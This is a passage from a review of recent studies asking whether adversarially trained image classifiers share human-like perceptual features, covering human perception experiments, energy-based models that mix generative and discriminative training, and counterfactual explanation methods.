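Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, reversed the procedure by starting from a photograph and changing it until people noticed. They used 1,000 photographs to find the main directions in which texture statistics vary at an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, then altered images along those directions. Eight participants saw the original and the altered image in random order, then saw one of the two again and said which it was. The researchers adjusted the size of the change based on each participant's answers.

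Participants noticed changes to late-layer features when the image had changed relatively little. Changes to early-layer features had to alter the image much more before participants noticed them, by all four of the study's image measures. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's late features match human sensitivity better than its early ones. They also cite earlier work in which attacks on a robust network's late activations changed the category that people saw.

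The study measures human perception directly, which is rare in this field. But it can't show that adversarial training caused the match, because participants saw no images made with an ordinary network. The images also appeared 4 to 12 degrees away from where participants were looking. Vision is less sharp there, so the fine patterns that early layers respond to may have been hard to see whatever network produced the images.

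### Between classifying and generating

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, examined how the training objective affects likeness to human vision. They used joint energy-based models, whose logits provide both class probabilities and a density for the image. Training maximized

α · r · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(k | x)

where r rescales the first term so that the two terms have comparable effects on the weights. At α = 0 the network only learns to classify, and at α = 1 it only learns to model the images. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions, in steps of 0.1, and kept the architecture and data the same within each comparison. They tested them on six benchmarks.

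| Benchmark | What it compares with people | Best α | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | Which of two distorted patches looks more like the original | 0.6 | 83% agreement |
| Gloss | How shiny a surface looks | 0.5 | None measured |
| CIFAR-10H | How answers spread over classes for ambiguous images | 0.8 | Cross-entropy of 0.55 |
| Distorted photographs | Which images lead to errors | About 0.5–0.6 | Consistency of 0.39 |
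| Shape against texture | Which cue decides when the two conflict | About 0.5–0.6 | 96% shape |
| ClickMe | Which parts of an image matter for recognition | 0.3 | 1, after normalization |

Neither α = 0 nor α = 1 was best on any benchmark. The result at α = 1 is less surprising, since a network that never learns from labels is bound to do badly on tests that require it to name classes. Reliance on shape rose steadily with α, to nearly 70% in the best mixed networks, so intermediate values are preferable only if accuracy is also considered. The comparison with α = 0 is more informative, because it shows that learning to model images can make a classifier more human-like when its architecture and data stay the same.

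But better pictures did not always go with more human-like judgements. In the gloss experiment, the generated surfaces generally looked more plausible as α increased, but agreement with people's ratings peaked at α = 0.5. The best value was even lower on ClickMe, which compares a network's saliency maps with the image regions that people found useful. None of the six benchmarks involves adversarial attacks, and Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that resembling humans does not guarantee robustness or safety and can mean sharing human errors and biases.

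### Counterfactuals that depend on robust networks

Some recent methods assume that robust networks have learned human-like features. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* cites work on aligned gradients, including that of Kaur, Ganz, Srinivas and Shah and their colleagues, to justify using a robust network to measure distances between images. The method is meant to explain an ordinary classifier by changing an image, say of a cat, until the classifier labels it a dog.

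The method uses an image generator to build a sequence of pictures from the cat to a real example of a dog. It then adjusts the sequence to make the steps small, where the size of a step is

Σₖ wₖ ‖hₖ(xᵢ₊₁) − hₖ(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ are neighbouring pictures, hₖ stands for the activations at layer k of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and wₖ is a weight. Finally, the method moves the last picture back toward the cat as long as the classifier still labels it a dog.

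The evidence includes measurements as well as printed examples. The table compares the method with the best of four earlier methods on animal photographs. The Fréchet distance measures how far the altered images are from real images of the target class. The semantic margin is positive if an altered image is closer to real images of the target class than to images of other classes.

| Measure | New method | Best earlier method | Network used for scoring |
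|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changed predictions | 95% | 98% | The explained classifier |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 8.3 | 12.7 | Ordinary |
| LPIPS distance from the original (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.59 | Ordinary |
| Robust Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 9.1 | 28.3 | Adversarially trained |
| Semantic margin (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.05 | Adversarially trained |

Changing the prediction is evidently easy, and the differences are in how it changes. The largest advantages appear when an adversarially trained network scores the images. For the semantic margin, that network is an Inception-V3 that was not used to make the images, which avoids the most direct circularity. But if adversarially trained networks share a tendency to rely on backgrounds, scoring with a second one won't reveal the first one's error. The advantages on the ordinary measures are smaller but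 don't have this problem. No people judged the images.

Even a perfect picture would reveal little about the classifier being explained. The search starts from a photograph of a real dog, and the generator and the robust network keep the result looking like an animal, so the picture would probably contain dog features whatever the classifier had learned. It shows that the classifier classifies this image as a dog. To test whether the visible features matter, one could copy only the changed head into the original photograph and check whether the prediction still changes.

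A side experiment is more informative about robust networks themselves. It compared an ordinary and a robust classifier using a simpler search, which follows only the classifier's gradient through the same generator. The standard Fréchet distance was 25.4 with the ordinary classifier and 13.2 with the robust one, and LPIPS fell from 0.89 to 0.41. Since the generator and the search were the same, the improvement must have come from the classifier.

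*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* acknowledges that its distances are most reliable for images similar to the robust network's training data. Two of its three datasets, human faces and plant leaves, differ from the everyday objects that make up most of ImageNet. Training a network to distinguish ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, would do little to teach it what a diseased leaf looks like.

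### Human-like features or natural-image statistics

The best argument that alignment is evidence of human-like features is that robust networks do better on very different tests. Their gradients highlight the digit in BlockMNIST and the more informative pixels in photographs, people recognize more of their metamers, and a search through a fixed generator finds more realistic images when it follows their gradients. The metamer experiments used human judges and a control with random perturbations, and neither smoother images nor a different search procedure fully reproduced the benefit. A network that had learned none of the features people recognize in a class would be unlikely to do better on all of these tests. The evidence is partial because late-stage metamers are still far less recognizable than photographs.

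The opposing argument is that readable gradients require only a training objective that suppresses unnecessary sensitivity and images with the statistics of photographs. Once a network stops responding to static, it must be responding to patterns that vary visibly between photographs, which people are good at recognizing. The labels determine which of these patterns the network keeps, but any pattern that predicts the label will do, such as a lake. On this view, removing fine detail should make networks more human-like without teaching them anything new about the classes. The AlexNet variant with filtered detail fits that prediction. So does a result by Wolff and colleagues (2026), which Chang Ortega and colleagues cite, that blurring an ordinary classifier's input reproduces part of the apparent advantage of generative models in shape bias and likeness to humans.

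Both arguments can be right, because the features that vary visibly between photographs include those that define the classes. The first supports the conclusion that a robust network responds to things people can see. The second explains why responding to such things is not the same as having learned what a dog or a waterbird is. To test how much the two differ, one could train two robust networks on the same photographs of birds against varied backgrounds, labeling the photographs by bird for one network and by background for the other. If both networks' gradients were equally easy to read, a viewer could tell from them which pattern each network had learned, but could not tell from their clarity whether it was the right one.
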